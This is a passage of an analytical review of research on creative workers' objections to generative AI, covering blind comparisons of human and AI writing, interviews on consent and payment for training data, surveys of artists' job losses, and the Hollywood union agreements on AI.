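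The Enthusiast replies that prompting has its own resistance, because people have to work out what they want when a result isn't quite right. The Skeptic accepts this but distinguishes resistance that teaches someone about the work from resistance that teaches them to manage the system. People who prompt also express themselves in words, whereas people who sketch think in marks like those of the finished work. The Enthusiast's other good point is that earlier tools also had constraints, which shaped the kind of judgment that artists now want to protect.

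Saharan and colleagues mostly agree with the Skeptic about what artists could lose, but they don't want artists to refuse AI altogether. They recommend that artists keep asking when to use it and when not to, and that designers build tools that slow people down at important decisions. Not all friction is worth keeping. Some of the Photoshop users in Swift and Chattopadhyay's study worked with nudes and constantly got warnings from Adobe's content filter, which presumably didn't help them learn about making pictures.

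The paper cites two experiments that support the Skeptic. In one, by McGuire and colleagues, people were less creative when they revised an AI draft than when they wrote something themselves, unless the task cast them as co-creators. In the other, by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues, seeing AI pictures early could make people fixate on the first plausible idea. The exception in the first experiment gives the Enthusiast some support, because it suggests that the harm depends on how people use AI. But neither experiment shows what happens to someone's judgment over several years, which is what the two characters disagree about.

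Experiments could test whether making art builds judgment and whether people find fewer ideas when they prompt an AI, but not whether effort deserves admiration or whether a shaky line matters. A drawing school could randomly assign new students to three groups. One group would work without AI, one could generate pictures from the start of each project, and one could do so only after finishing a draft by hand. A year later, all the students would draw something without AI and identify problems in other people's unfinished drawings. Teachers who didn't know which group each student had been in would mark the results.

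If all three groups did equally well, the Skeptic's main worry would look mistaken. If only the students who had generated pictures from the start were worse at finding faults, when students started using AI would matter more than whether they used it. Marks for finished pictures made with AI wouldn't test this worry, because the Skeptic says it isn't really about the finished product.

Researchers could test the claim about ideas by asking artists to write down what they intend before they begin and to explain afterwards what changed and why. Artists who think while drawing should often depart from their plans. If artists who prompt depart from theirs just as often, and can explain the changes just as well, then the Enthusiast is right that prompting can be a way of thinking too.

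## Whether the objection depends on AI work being poor

Artists who defend process often also call AI work soulless, generic or full of mistakes. If that were their main objection, better software would resolve it, and the software has improved a great deal since these interviews began. In studies, artists and readers have been unable to tell some AI work from a person's, or have liked it better.

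### What "soulless" means

*Exploring the Collaborative Co-Creation Process with AI* (2025) reports two different objections to AI music from music students. One student said that it lacked "a certain amount of rawness". Another said that people relate the Fifth Symphony to Beethoven's own experience and ideas, and asked how anyone could relate a piece to an AI model in that way. A better model might fix the lack of rawness, since that is a fault in the sound. The second objection is about where the music comes from, so it would apply even to an AI symphony as good as the Fifth.

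People often combine complaints about the quality of AI work with other objections to it. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of public discussion about ChatGPT, reproduces replies to a tweet about a children's book made with AI. A fine artist called the book "badly cobbled together STOLEN art and words" and "a soulless cash grab". Making the book well would resolve only the complaint about workmanship.

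If a lack of soul were visible in the work, people who dislike AI art should be able to see it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test that a blogger posted in late 2024. In the test, 11,123 people judged whether a person or an AI had made each of 50 pictures, and the median score was 60 per cent. Among the people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47 per cent chose an AI picture as their favourite, and 80 per cent of those believed that a person had made it, even though the group with the lowest opinion scored 63.9 per cent overall, better than any other opinion group.

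The test also let people explain their verdicts on six of the pictures. When an explanation included words such as "soulless" or "generic", the verdict was "AI" 78 per cent of the time. The researchers couldn't tell whether people noticed something missing and concluded that the picture was AI, or suspected AI first and then found the picture lacking.

These results count against the claim that viewers can see a soul in a picture, but not against wanting a person behind it. People in this test named their favourites only after judging all the pictures, so anyone who cared about the maker would naturally have chosen from the ones they thought a person had made.

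Trained viewers are better at telling AI images from human art. In *Organic or Diffused* (2024), the general public couldn't tell them apart, professional artists did better, and experts did best. The experts looked for physically impossible features and for mistakes that a professional would avoid. In the blogger's test, though, self-described art experts scored only 66.9 per cent, against 59 per cent for people who knew almost nothing about art. The blogger had left out AI pictures with obvious defects, so the experts had fewer flaws to find.

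A label can also change how people judge the same work. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one story in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people compared pairs of passages and chose the one that better matched the intended style.

| Labels on the passages | How often people chose the AI version |
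|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% |

The human label also named Queneau, so some of the difference may come from respect for a famous writer. The researchers tried more neutral labels, but only on AI judges.

*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) calls the research on how viewers perceive AI art inconclusive because the results vary with the audience and the medium. That is fair, but few of these viewers were artists, and a professional could reply that public taste doesn't determine whether the work is good.

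### Writers against AI

The judges in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) included professionals. Chakrabarty and Dhillon recruited 28 writers aged 25 to 35. All but one had finished or were taking a master of fine arts (MFA) in creative writing at an American university, and several have since signed contracts with major publishers.

The writers imitated 50 acclaimed authors in excerpts of 200 to 450 words. For each author, they received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of a real passage to recreate. The summary for Ottessa Moshfegh, for example, described a narrator who keeps rewatching news footage of the September 11 attacks. Three writers imitated each author, earning $75 an excerpt with no time limit.

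GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions. The researchers also bought the e-books of 30 of the authors, all living, and trained a separate version of GPT-4o further on each author's books (fine-tuning), leaving out the passage it would have to recreate.

The 28 writers and 131 lay readers recruited online then judged pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. Three writers or five lay readers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The AI excerpt came from a prompted model in 150 pairs and from a fine-tuned one in 90.

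| Judges and question | AI preferred, prompted models | AI preferred, fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, on quality | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| Lay readers, on quality | 56.0% | 68.9% |
| Writers, on likeness to the author's style | 28.0% | 81.1% |
| Lay readers, on likeness to the author's style | 47.3% | 80.0% |

The writers preferred human writing in 82.7 per cent of cases when the models had only a prompt, but they usually preferred the AI after fine-tuning. For example, Gemini's imitation of Roxane Gay, written from a prompt, called its narrator "a mess of contradictions" and later "a kaleidoscope of conflicting emotions". All three expert judges preferred the human version, in which the narrator compares herself to a rat she has seen in the subway. The fine-tuned model's imitation of George Saunders had a would-be assassin sit in a car eating Lorna Doones, a brand of biscuit, while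 he justified himself to God. All three judges preferred it to the human version, and one praised the biscuits for what they suggested about the man.

The complaint that AI writing is generic was accurate about the prompted models, but fine-tuning largely removed the cause. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, a companion study with 516 general readers, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) found that trained readers penalised prompted AI text partly for its clichés, and that this effect almost vanished after fine-tuning. An AI-text detector flagged 97 per cent of the prompted excerpts and 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones.

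Lay readers had different reasons for their choices, preferring writing that flowed and was easy to follow. One asked why the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for long sentences, were "so unbearably long". Lay readers also hardly agreed with one another, whereas the writers agreed moderately to substantially.

The experiment has limits that matter to artists. The writers were imitating other authors rather than writing in their own voices, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon admit that people with MFAs may not be especially good mimics. The fine-tuned models were trained on an author's complete works, while each writer had 20 samples and whatever they had already read. All the writers lived in the United States. Some writers refused to take part because the researchers work on AI, so those who took part may have been less hostile to AI than most.

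The excerpts were also very short. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54 per cent preferred the AI's. FlowingData (2026), a website about data and design, commented that such short passages don't need sustained coherence, and that longer ones would probably favour human writers "for now". Chakrabarty and Dhillon thought the AI models of the time couldn't sustain a long narrative but expected that to change. Their models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

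### Artists who graded imitations of their own work

Visual artists were less impressed in a study that used prompting alone. In *The Art That Poses Back*, Dinu, Mihail and colleagues (2026) asked 12 contemporary artists from Romania, Bulgaria, France, Austria and the United Kingdom for three works each. ChatGPT made two pastiches of each work, 72 in all. A pastiche openly imitates a style without copying a particular piece. ChatGPT was prompted to keep the artist's "spirit, technique and style" but change the composition and concept.

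On average, the artists rated the pastiches 3.58 out of 10 for how much they recognised their own style in them, and 4.83 for aesthetic or artistic value. Scores varied widely between artists. Ion Grigorescu had deliberately left his painting *Măriuca* visually unresolved. He thought ChatGPT had caught the spirit of the bed cover but overdone everything else, and compared its pictures to those of the Munich academy in 1900. Tom Chamberlain builds drawings by making, erasing and redrawing marks until the surface looks almost weightless. The pastiches made him want "more hand, more touch".

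Chamberlain's remark is about both quality and process. He missed the handwork because he could see that it was missing. Grigorescu also complains about something visible, but a viewer would have to know what he was trying to do to recognise it as a fault. Dinu and colleagues argue that in conceptual art the picture can't be separated from the thinking behind it, and ChatGPT had access only to the picture.

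The marks are harder to interpret than the comments. The artists knew that the pictures came from AI, and they weren't asked to grade any human imitations. They might have given a student's pastiche 3.58 too. The researchers conclude that AI remains far behind human artists, but the marks can't establish that without human pastiches for comparison. The researchers also used a single model and wrote the prompt themselves, and some of the originals were sculptures or installations that ChatGPT received only as photographs.

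The low marks are consistent with the writing experiment, where the writers also rejected most of what the models produced from a prompt. Nobody in this study trained a model on one artist's collected work, as Chakrabarty and Dhillon did for authors. Visual artists might have preferred the output of such a model, or found the same faults in it.

### Telling the writers what they had chosen

A few weeks after the judging ended, Chakrabarty and Dhillon invited the 28 writers to a debriefing, and 21 accepted. A few days before the interview, each writer received a spreadsheet of 15 pairs of excerpts with the judges' reasons. In ten pairs, another judge had preferred an AI excerpt to the writer's own, and in the other five, the writer had preferred an AI excerpt to a colleague's. One of the researchers then interviewed each writer online for an hour and read back what the writer had praised in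 the AI's work.

The researchers grouped the reactions into five themes:

| What the writers did | Example |
|---|---|
| Questioned their own criteria | One feared having looked "primarily for just readability" and missed something more original |
| Contrasted how people and AI work | One said AI can be "super polished on the first attempt", while they revise slowly |
| Looked for a technical explanation | One reasoned that a model fed an author's books would naturally pick up the author's patterns |
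| Felt shock | One was "pretty horrified" and had expected to be better at recognising AI |
| Revised their beliefs about AI | One hadn't thought that AI could understand irony |

Many of the writers lost confidence in their judgment. One, who often edits high-school essays and thought they were good at spotting AI in them, found the fine-tuned excerpts "surprising and frightening". Another expected to start running students' work through AI detectors. A writer who had imitated Roxane Gay, an author they admire, now doubted their own grasp of language. Another went back to their own work and asked, "What's the thing that is mine alone?" One was more disappointed that they had picked the AI than that others had, because "you want to always be picking the person".

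Several then described the value of writing differently, in what Chakrabarty and Dhillon call a move away from aesthetic quality and towards process, intention and human experience. The clearest example is a writer who distinguished writing for money from writing as "a way of seeing or a way of thinking", and said that AI removes what writing gives the writer.

Other examples fit that description less well. One writer said that literature should offer emotional catharsis and new ways of understanding the world, and another that it needs an insight that produces "something completely new". Both standards apply to the finished text, since a reader could find catharsis in an AI story and a critic could look for new ideas in one. These writers still cared about quality, but their standard was higher than a 450-word imitation can test.

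### Why some writers turned to process

The unkind explanation is that the writers were retreating from an objection about quality to one about process, which no blind comparison can refute. One said they had "always had faith" that people could tell human work from a machine's, and another had never thought a machine capable of style. The timing fits this explanation, because they made these comments just after learning that they had chosen the AI's work.

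But artists were already talking about process when they thought AI work was bad. Chakrabarty and Dhillon fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, so their debriefings came after that. Taylor and colleagues had finished interviewing queer artists in May 2024. One of those artists anticipated the argument that people should judge AI by its product, and answered that judging it that way makes for a "less empathetic more miserable world". The writers whom Guo and colleagues interviewed in 2023 and 2024 named craftsmanship among their values. *Constella* (2025) cites earlier research on the "emotional values of writing", which may suffer when AI leaves writers fewer chances to express their ideas themselves.

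AI was much less of a rival then. *Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant* (2022) had professional writers try an AI writing assistant, and none of them found it entirely suited to their goals. So artists didn't invent the value of process to explain away losing to AI, and the writers in the debriefings may have been stating more clearly what they already believed.

The earlier interviews can't show that these writers believed it, since they were with different people, many of whom worked in other art forms. They also can't show how much process mattered to anyone compared with quality. An artist who thinks that AI skips the important part and also makes ugly pictures has two reasons to reject it, and doesn't need to know which is decisive. It is easy to say that process matters most when the AI's picture is worse. The debriefed writers had to choose between process and quality,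 so their answers are more informative than the earlier ones, even though there were only 21 writers.

The interview may also have produced some of the answers. The interviewer, one of the researchers who had run the contest, asked prepared questions about what it meant to the writer that AI had produced work they admired and whether the discovery had affected their confidence. It is hard to answer such questions by saying that nothing much has changed.

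The spreadsheet exaggerated how often AI won. Each writer received 15 pairs in which the expert judges had preferred the AI excerpt, but the judges preferred the human excerpt in 158 of all 240 pairs, or about two-thirds. Because the researchers had no comparison group of writers who saw pairs that people had won, they couldn't tell whether seeing AI win caused the writers to talk about process as much as they did.

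However, none of the prepared questions mentions process or intention, so the writers seem to have brought up those ideas themselves. The interviewer began by asking each writer what they thought about AI and creative writing, before they discussed the results. Comparing these answers with what the same writers said later would help show who had changed their mind, but Chakrabarty and Dhillon don't report such a comparison.

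The explanations are compatible, and each probably fits some of the writers. The earlier interviews make it likely that many already valued process, and the questions prompted them to say so more forcefully than usual. A writer who had been sure that no machine could have style did lose a reason for objecting. Turning to another reason isn't necessarily dishonest, because people often find out which of their reasons matters most only after losing one.

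### When the AI's work is good

Artists who rely on complaints about faults and clichés will have to keep revising them as the software changes, though they may find new complaints. The Chinese painters whom Meng and colleagues followed grew tired of polished images, and a writer in the debriefings thought that MFA programmes would have to favour distinctive styles because AI is so good at established ones. But a distinctive style stops protecting a writer once somebody fine-tunes a model on it. In the companion study, the fine-tuned models did better than the human writers on quality for 28 of the 30 authors.

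The objections about process hold up better because they don't depend on the AI's work being poor, whichever of the four things an artist means by process. A writer who thinks by writing loses the chance to do so when a model writes the story, however good the story is.

The wish for a human maker also persists when AI work is good, but it depends on readers knowing who made the work. One of the debriefed writers said that people buy a book expecting "another mind at work on the other side", and wanted publishers to disclose AI use. All the judging in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment was blind, so the experiment can't show whether readers would still have preferred the AI writing if they had known its source. Haverals and Martin's results suggest that some would have changed their choice, though in their study correct labels only made readers about equally likely to prefer either version.

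Better AI makes the economic objection stronger, because artists lose commissions only to programs whose work is usable. One of the debriefed writers called AI a threat to making a living from writing, and another worried most about new authors trying to publish a first book. Chakrabarty and colleagues calculated that the writers in the study would charge $25,000 for a 100,000-word manuscript, while fine-tuning a model and generating that many words cost a median of $81 per author. The $81 covers only the raw text, which a person would still have to guide and edit into a book.

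The complaint about theft also grows stronger as AI work improves. GPT-4o lost most of its comparisons on quality at first, but won most of them after the researchers trained it on the complete works of the authors it was imitating. The researchers had bought those books, but the authors had not agreed to be imitated.

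## Whether consent, credit and pay would settle the conflict

Chakrabarty and Dhillon fine-tuned GPT-4o on authors' books without asking them first, and paid for only one copy of each e-book. The authors might have minded less if the researchers had asked and had paid for more copies. Artists often sum up such demands as the "three Cs" of consent, credit and compensation. According to *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, Monica Boța-Moisin coined the phrase in 2017 in a campaign to protect Indigenous peoples' cultural property, and creative workers took it up after generative AI arrived.

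Whether consent, credit and pay would satisfy artists depends on whether they object only to the terms on which companies build and use AI or at least partly to the technology itself. Two teams of researchers asked creative workers what terms they would accept. Evidence also comes from Hollywood, where unions have won some rules on AI, and from a group of designers trained in Turkey, who hardly worried about training data.

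### What writers would ask for

Gero, Desai and colleagues (2025) interviewed 33 novelists, poets, essayists, journalists and fan-fiction writers in the United States and Canada for *Creative Writers' Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models*. Most interviews were online, and each lasted about an hour. Eleven of the writers made most of their income from creative writing. To get a varied group, the researchers emailed strangers and posted on forums for writers who use AI. Only three participants had never tried AI in their writing.

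The interviewers asked each writer to imagine that a company had trained a model on several of their books and was charging a monthly subscription for it. They then changed one detail at a time. In one version a university had built the model for research, and in another a non-profit was giving everyone free access. They also varied what people used the model for, such as writing cover letters, writing short stories or diagnosing rare diseases. This is a good way to separate objections to the terms from objections to the technology, because a writer who minds one version and not another must be objecting to the detail that changed.

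Most of the writers did not oppose training in principle. They learn from other writers and expect others to learn from them, and one novelist said, "We're all building off of each other constantly." A few liked the idea of being in the training data. A novelist who had never used a chatbot thought that influencing how a machine thinks was a more likely way to earn a place in history than an encyclopedia entry. Some writers of colour wanted their work included because the models need more diversity. A Black writer worried instead that a model blending everybody's work would encourage the idea of an art without race, which would suit people who already have power.

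The conditions writers named depended on how they made a living. Professional writers were the most likely to ask for money, and generally wanted it regardless of who built the model. A romance novelist said she has a house to pay for and children to feed. Another novelist said that NASA would have to pay a lot for their expertise, and saw no reason why a technology company shouldn't. Many of the other writers would charge a rich company but not a non-profit. Gero and colleagues think payment mattered to these writers partly as a sign of respect for their labour.

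Some artists wanted to know what they would be contributing to. One poet compared contributing to showing work in somebody else's exhibition, where an artist would want to know what the exhibition was about. Another said they would be much more interested in taking part if they knew the purpose. Several said they would gladly help a model that taught people to read or reached people without other education.

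Money would not have resolved every worry. An essayist who had written throughout their gender transitions didn't mind readers finding the old pieces online, with their dates visible, but feared what people might do with the words once a model had removed the context. The essayist also described a colleague who had written a book about being assaulted, and called it a "literal haunting" that the colleague's words about the attacker remain in models trained on the book. Writers of work like this need to be able to refuse some uses and allow others, whatever the fee.

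### Why they doubted the promises

In August 2023 *The Atlantic* reported that developers had trained models on Books3, a collection of pirated books. One of the novelists found their work in it and emailed their agent, who had received dozens of similar emails that week and knew of no way to opt out.

Writers are used to having some control over how their work is used. Their contracts cover foreign editions and film rights, and one novelist gets pirated copies taken down by asking the publisher to send a letter. The writers knew of no equivalent for training data, and several thought a company could hardly remove a book from a finished model.

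Some interviewees also doubted that anyone could enforce limits on how a model is used. A fantasy novelist would consider agreeing to training if nobody could use the model to compete with them, but expected that "people are just gonna lie" and deny they were writing a novel. A writer with experience of AI thought somebody might audit the big companies, but that anyone can now release a small model. Others judged technology companies by their record. One recalled that Uber had put its cars on the road and Google had photographed people's houses, then waited to see who complained.

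This distrust is based on past behaviour, so it can't show that a company would break a signed agreement. It counts more against an opt-out than against a licence, because an opt-out leaves writers to find out what a company has taken and then trust its promise to stop. Under a licence, the company has to produce a contract for every book, which an auditor could check. But a licence doesn't stop users lying about their novels. Writers early in their careers may also sign whatever a publisher puts in front of them, as several of the established novelists feared.

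Scale was the other difficulty. Gero and colleagues put the training data of GPT-3, a model from 2020, at 700 gigabytes. A 100,000-word novel takes up roughly 0.6 megabytes, a little under one-millionth of that. (The researchers give a much smaller share, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) If a company divided $100 million among everyone in the data in proportion to the length of their work, the novelist would get about $86. With the 15 terabytes used to train the later Llama 3, the novelist would get about $4.

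The writers expected individual payments to be small. One said, "I don't actually want a check for 23 cents." The essayist thought that such a small sum shouldn't count as compensation. Six writers wanted credit, as well as money or instead of it, but one of them admitted that nobody would read a list of 864,000 names. A novelist and journalist who uses AI thought that companies should instead compensate the whole profession for the disruption, perhaps through grants or a tax. Another writer suggested something like stock options.

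When a model is fine-tuned on one novelist, all of the extra training comes from that novelist's books, so a royalty would be easy to calculate and might be worth having. Payment therefore looks more promising for imitation of a particular artist than for general training, and imitation is also where artists have the most to lose.

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, surveyed 2,400 of its members at the end of 2023 and found that almost all of them opposed training AI on their work without permission. Gero and colleagues' interviews with 33 writers suggest that many of those members might have agreed to training on the right terms. However, most of the 33 thought the AI of the time wrote too badly to compete with them, and they might be harder to persuade now.

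### Consent that has to be renewed

*Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* is based on interviews with seven artists or designers, six writers and seven programmers. Twelve of the participants were employees and eight were freelancers. Almost all of them wanted a company to ask before training on their work. But one programmer who didn't mind helping to train today's weak tools said he would be far more reluctant if they became good enough to threaten his job prospects.

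The researchers therefore recommend asking people again as the technology advances, with enough time and information to decide. They add that someone who refuses later should not be able to make a company remove their work from a model it has already trained. This spares companies from rebuilding their models, but it weakens the protection a great deal, because the programmer would be withdrawing permission only after his code had helped make the tool that worried him.

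Some employees could hardly refuse consent. One software engineer said of his company, "we can't really tell them they can't use our code". The researchers suggest that employees could decide collectively, for example through works councils, which represent staff in some European countries. But competition law generally prevents American freelancers from bargaining as a group. Most participants didn't belong to a union.

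Credit was less popular than the slogan implies. A freelance writer thought she wasn't famous enough for it to matter, and some employees thought any credit belonged to their company. Other artists didn't want their names associated with the results. A product designer said he would be furious if a far-right group made pictures with a model trained on his work. An industrial designer brought up the inventor of the Keurig coffee machine, who came to regret the waste it produced. Credit works well when an artist has approved the final piece, as on a film poster, but crediting artists for a model's output would attach their names to thousands of pictures they had never seen.

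Everyone wanted pay, though many employees thought their salary covered it, but only while they worked at the company. They made an exception for personal work. The designer who worried about far-right groups didn't much mind his employer training on the designs he made for work, but he never wanted anyone to profit from "the stuff that I really care about". The queer artists in Taylor and colleagues' study, who often made art as gifts, reacted similarly. The designer would need to be able to refuse the use of his personal work.

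These participants were probably easier to satisfy than most artists. All seven programmers were employees, and the employees tended to be less attached to their work than the freelancers were. We can't infer that illustrators will be as calm about their portfolios as the programmers were about company code.

Several of their worries would also have remained under any agreement about training data. A writer who sells her services on Fiverr, a freelancing website, was getting far fewer orders than she used to. A film and games artist expected studios, already nervous about anything new, to use AI to make more and more sequels.

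### How AI reaches professional artists at work

Consent and credit concern how companies build models, but the artists Jiang and colleagues surveyed said more about how employers, clients and the public use those models.

The researchers recruited 35 of the 378 artists at a convention for professionals or through artists they trusted. The other 343 came from social media and had to supply evidence, such as a portfolio, before they received a personal link to the survey. The questions were optional, and nobody was paid for answering. More than half of the artists lived in the United States.

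They were about as hostile as a group can be. The 85 per cent who never used generative AI in their work were not the only ones who disliked it. Ninety-nine per cent did, and 92 per cent disliked it strongly. Eighty per cent thought that they were competing with it. Most also thought that it had already hurt their careers:

| What AI had affected | Share of artists who said the effect was negative |
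|---|---|
| Opportunities to earn | 90% |
| Career growth | 77% |
| Job security or steady clients | 75% |
| Whether the career could last | 74% |
| Future of the career | 61% |
| Own power to negotiate | 57% |
| Income | 54% |

The top and bottom rows show that nine in ten saw fewer opportunities, but only a little over half had lost income, and 43 per cent reported no effect on it. Some who saw fewer opportunities but lost no income may have made up for lost jobs elsewhere, or may be describing losses they expect. Artists also can't easily tell why a client stopped calling. Kawakami and Venkatagiri's analysis of artists' social media posts, which Jiang and colleagues cite, found similar complaints about lower income, fewer jobs, stress and mutual suspicion. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but people with a grievance are more likely both to post about it and to fill in a survey.

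We can't tell from the 99 per cent figure whether the artists object to the technology or the terms, because the researchers didn't ask how they would feel about a model trained with permission. The comments include both kinds of objection. One illustrator tried Midjourney during testing and stopped after learning that the developers had used artists' work without asking. Another tried to use AI for pictures and short animations but stopped because the results were never usable. Better terms might have won back the first illustrator, but they wouldn't have made the results usable for the second.

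A third of the artists said their bosses or clients neither encouraged nor discouraged AI, and the rest were split about evenly between the two. Those who were encouraged tended to have formal jobs, where managers expected AI to save time. One artist's boss said that employees who wanted a future at the company needed to "embrace Ai", although every department trying to do so had reported mixed results. An animator said AI was "highly encouraged to the point that it feels mandatory". Those who were discouraged were mostly freelancers or worked directly with clients, and the clients worried about copyright, quality, confidentiality and their own reputation.

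Salaried artists therefore have more secure incomes but can find it harder to refuse AI, while freelancers can choose their clients but may run out of them. One comics artist has a "somewhat curated clientele", many of whom come partly because the artist doesn't use AI. An illustrator who also prints by traditional methods has gained customers since AI pictures spread. Artists who sell at conventions often find that organisers ban AI work. But one graphic designer now survives on a single contract for work too specialised to replace easily, a costume designer plans to leave for a PhD outside the arts, and an art director has lost their job.

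Refusing also doesn't keep AI out of artists' work. Forty-five per cent of the artists came across AI-generated images in their practice every day, and some had to use them. Clients have sent AI images as a starting point to a 3D artist who doesn't generate pictures. An illustrator stopped using Adobe's programs altogether, though the profession relies on them, for fear that the company would train AI on a client's work.

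Artists who had never used AI also had to convince strangers that they hadn't. One illustrator and designer thought people online now look at art more to work out whether AI made it than to enjoy it, and described the anxiety of "proving you are a real person now". Consent and payment for training data would not have relieved this anxiety.

Individual artists have little power to change any of this, and few of them had a union to help. Thirty-eight per cent worked in a field with organised labour, but only 12 per cent were union members.

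### What Hollywood's unions won

Film workers are much better organised. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike for 148 days (Sönmez and Gülay, 2026, *The New Threshold of Creative Labor*), and actors for 118. The studios had wanted to scan background actors and reuse their likenesses indefinitely, and to have AI draft or edit scripts (Quartz, 2026).

For *Hollywood Film Workers Strike Against AI*, Halperin (2024) joined the picket lines and interviewed 15 film workers, including writers, actors and members of the union for film crews. Halperin argues that they opposed the ways studios might use AI to undermine their labour and craft, rather than AI itself. Some feared that studios would automate the work of cast and crew, that AI would disrupt roles on a production, and that their own contributions would come to seem trivial or become invisible.

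Halperin also lists eight human qualities of filmmaking that AI threatens, among them slowness, spontaneity, physicality, and "heart and soul". Their loss is harder to blame on studios. A contract can limit how many people a studio replaces, but generated footage would lack physicality even if a workers' cooperative made it. Halperin sees labour and craft as dependent on each other, which is reasonable, since a film made slowly needs people with the time to make it. But a filmmaker with a secure job could still miss working slowly. The full study, which Halperin wrote with Rosner and announced in the newsletter *Sporadic Design Research* in February 2025, is titled "AI Is Soulless", an objection to AI itself.

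The strikes led to agreements that come close to testing consent, credit and pay as remedies. According to Rutgers University, the actors' agreement, which members ratified in December 2023, contained their union's first protections on AI. *Dream machine* sets out the current rules. Studios must get an actor's explicit consent 48 hours before making a digital replica, and must pay for it. Writers may use AI if they disclose it, but a studio can't force them to use it. Studios also can't credit AI as an author or use it to reduce a writer's residuals, the payments writers receive when a film or programme is shown again.

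These rules give film workers the right to consent, to be paid and to refuse to use AI, but they haven't ended the conflict. Executives and insiders describe studios lying about how much AI they use for storyboards, visual effects and editing, to avoid union grievances and audience anger. Nobody has counted how often this happens. The rules about writers would allow much of this AI use anyway, because a writer's right to refuse AI doesn't stop a studio from using it in another department. In animation, the Animation Guild estimates that 21 per cent of tasks are already open to automation and that nearly 40,000 jobs in California are at risk.

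The crews' union published its own AI principles in 2023, which Duke University summarises as accepting AI as a tool for members as long as no member loses a job. Members have lost jobs since, though not necessarily because of AI. If the principles reflect what the union wants, secure work would settle its dispute with the studios, but it wouldn't necessarily satisfy members who think AI makes soulless films.

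Attitudes in Hollywood may also have softened. Quartz reports that Sandra Bullock told colleagues at an industry summit to "lean into" AI, and that three years after the strikes this sounds more like common sense than betrayal. The contracts may have reassured people, or people may have decided that AI was coming whatever they thought. A famous actor also has less to fear from AI than a storyboard artist does.

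### Designers who worried little about copyright

Another way to test the three Cs is to see what artists still complain about when they don't much mind how companies collected the training data. Between September and November 2023, Öztaş and Arda (2025), in *Re-evaluating creative labor in the age of artificial intelligence*, interviewed 14 creative workers who had trained in Turkey. Most were designers in Istanbul, while one lived in Paris and another in Berlin. The interviews were in Turkish and lasted 47 minutes on average. The researchers chose people who already used generative AI at work, so the study doesn't cover Turkish artists who refuse it.

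The participants knew that AI copies and mixes other people's work, but only a few worried about infringing copyright. Most thought that whoever wrote the prompt owned the picture. Many liked what AI did for them. One artist, Adem (a pseudonym), drew when he was younger but never developed the skill, and can now make the pictures he imagines.

They nevertheless had several of the same complaints as refusers. All of them felt obliged to keep up with new technology. Seda, a graphic designer, thought designers who couldn't use AI would probably have no place in the profession, and some clients were asking for AI work. Rüzgar, an animator, thought writing prompts and choosing among the results wasn't very creative and limited the fun. Even Adem often wanted to do the work himself because he enjoyed it.

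Koray, a designer for 20 years, described a loss that payment for training data would not make up. When clients asked why a job took so long, designers used to be able to tell them to try it themselves, but now clients can do the work with generative AI. "The rug has been pulled out from under us," he said. Designers' fees depended partly on other people being unable to do the work, and a model trained entirely on licensed pictures would remove that advantage just as effectively.

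Several participants also needed other people less. Eren, who makes motion graphics, said AI could replace the conversations in which he used to develop ideas, so he could isolate himself completely. Aras, an art director, compared the software to a whole creative team working under him. Öztaş and Arda call such an artist "the lonely creator". They think creative work depends on cooperation, and that people who direct a model are drawing on the past labour of artists they never meet. Their argument owes a lot to Marxist theory, and not everybody will share their regret. Aras seemed quite happy with the software, though the people he would otherwise have hired might not be.

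All 14 interviewees believed in late 2023 that clients would still need human creatives. Image generators were far less capable then, and the interviewees might be less confident today.

### Which objections would remain

The table sets the main objections against four remedies. "Licensed training data" means a company trains only on work whose makers have agreed and been paid. "Credit" means naming those makers. "Secure pay" means artists can count on a living, whatever effect AI has. The last remedy is a right to refuse AI at work without punishment.

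| Objection | Licensed training data | Credit | Secure pay | Right not to use AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies trained AI without asking | Partly remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| AI takes work and lowers pay | Remains | Remains | Met | Remains |
| Bosses and clients push artists to use AI | Remains | Remains | Partly remains | Partly remains |
| AI skips the making | Remains | Remains | Partly remains | Partly remains |
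| People suspect artists of using AI | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |

Licensing would satisfy most of Gero and colleagues' writers in principle. It wouldn't fully resolve the objection to training without permission, because employees may be unable to refuse and writers doubted that anyone could control what people do with a finished model. Credit doesn't replace permission. Some writers wanted credit with or instead of payment, while some creative workers in another study would have preferred to stay anonymous. Secure pay wouldn't be enough either, since most of Taylor and colleagues' participants didn't make a living from their art and still called the training theft. The illustrator who gave up Adobe's programs was worried about what the company might take, so a right not to use AI wouldn't have helped.

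**Lost work.** Artists can still lose commissions to a licensed model, which is why the fantasy novelist asked for a ban on competing uses. Credit is unlikely to bring in work if nobody reads the names. Secure pay would answer the objection almost by definition, and the film crews' union has said in effect that it would accept AI on that condition. But secure pay is hard to provide, especially for freelancers, who can't bargain together. The right to refuse AI lets artists compete against it, which has worked for the illustrator, who found new customers, but not for the designer, who has one contract left.

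A manager can pressure artists to use a licensed AI program as easily as an unlicensed one, and credit doesn't change that. Savings make it easier to turn down a client, but the artists under most pressure in Jiang and colleagues' survey tended to have formal jobs, so a steady income isn't enough protection. The obvious remedy is a right to refuse. Hollywood's writers have one, but a studio can still use AI itself, and a freelancer who refuses can lose the next job to someone who doesn't.

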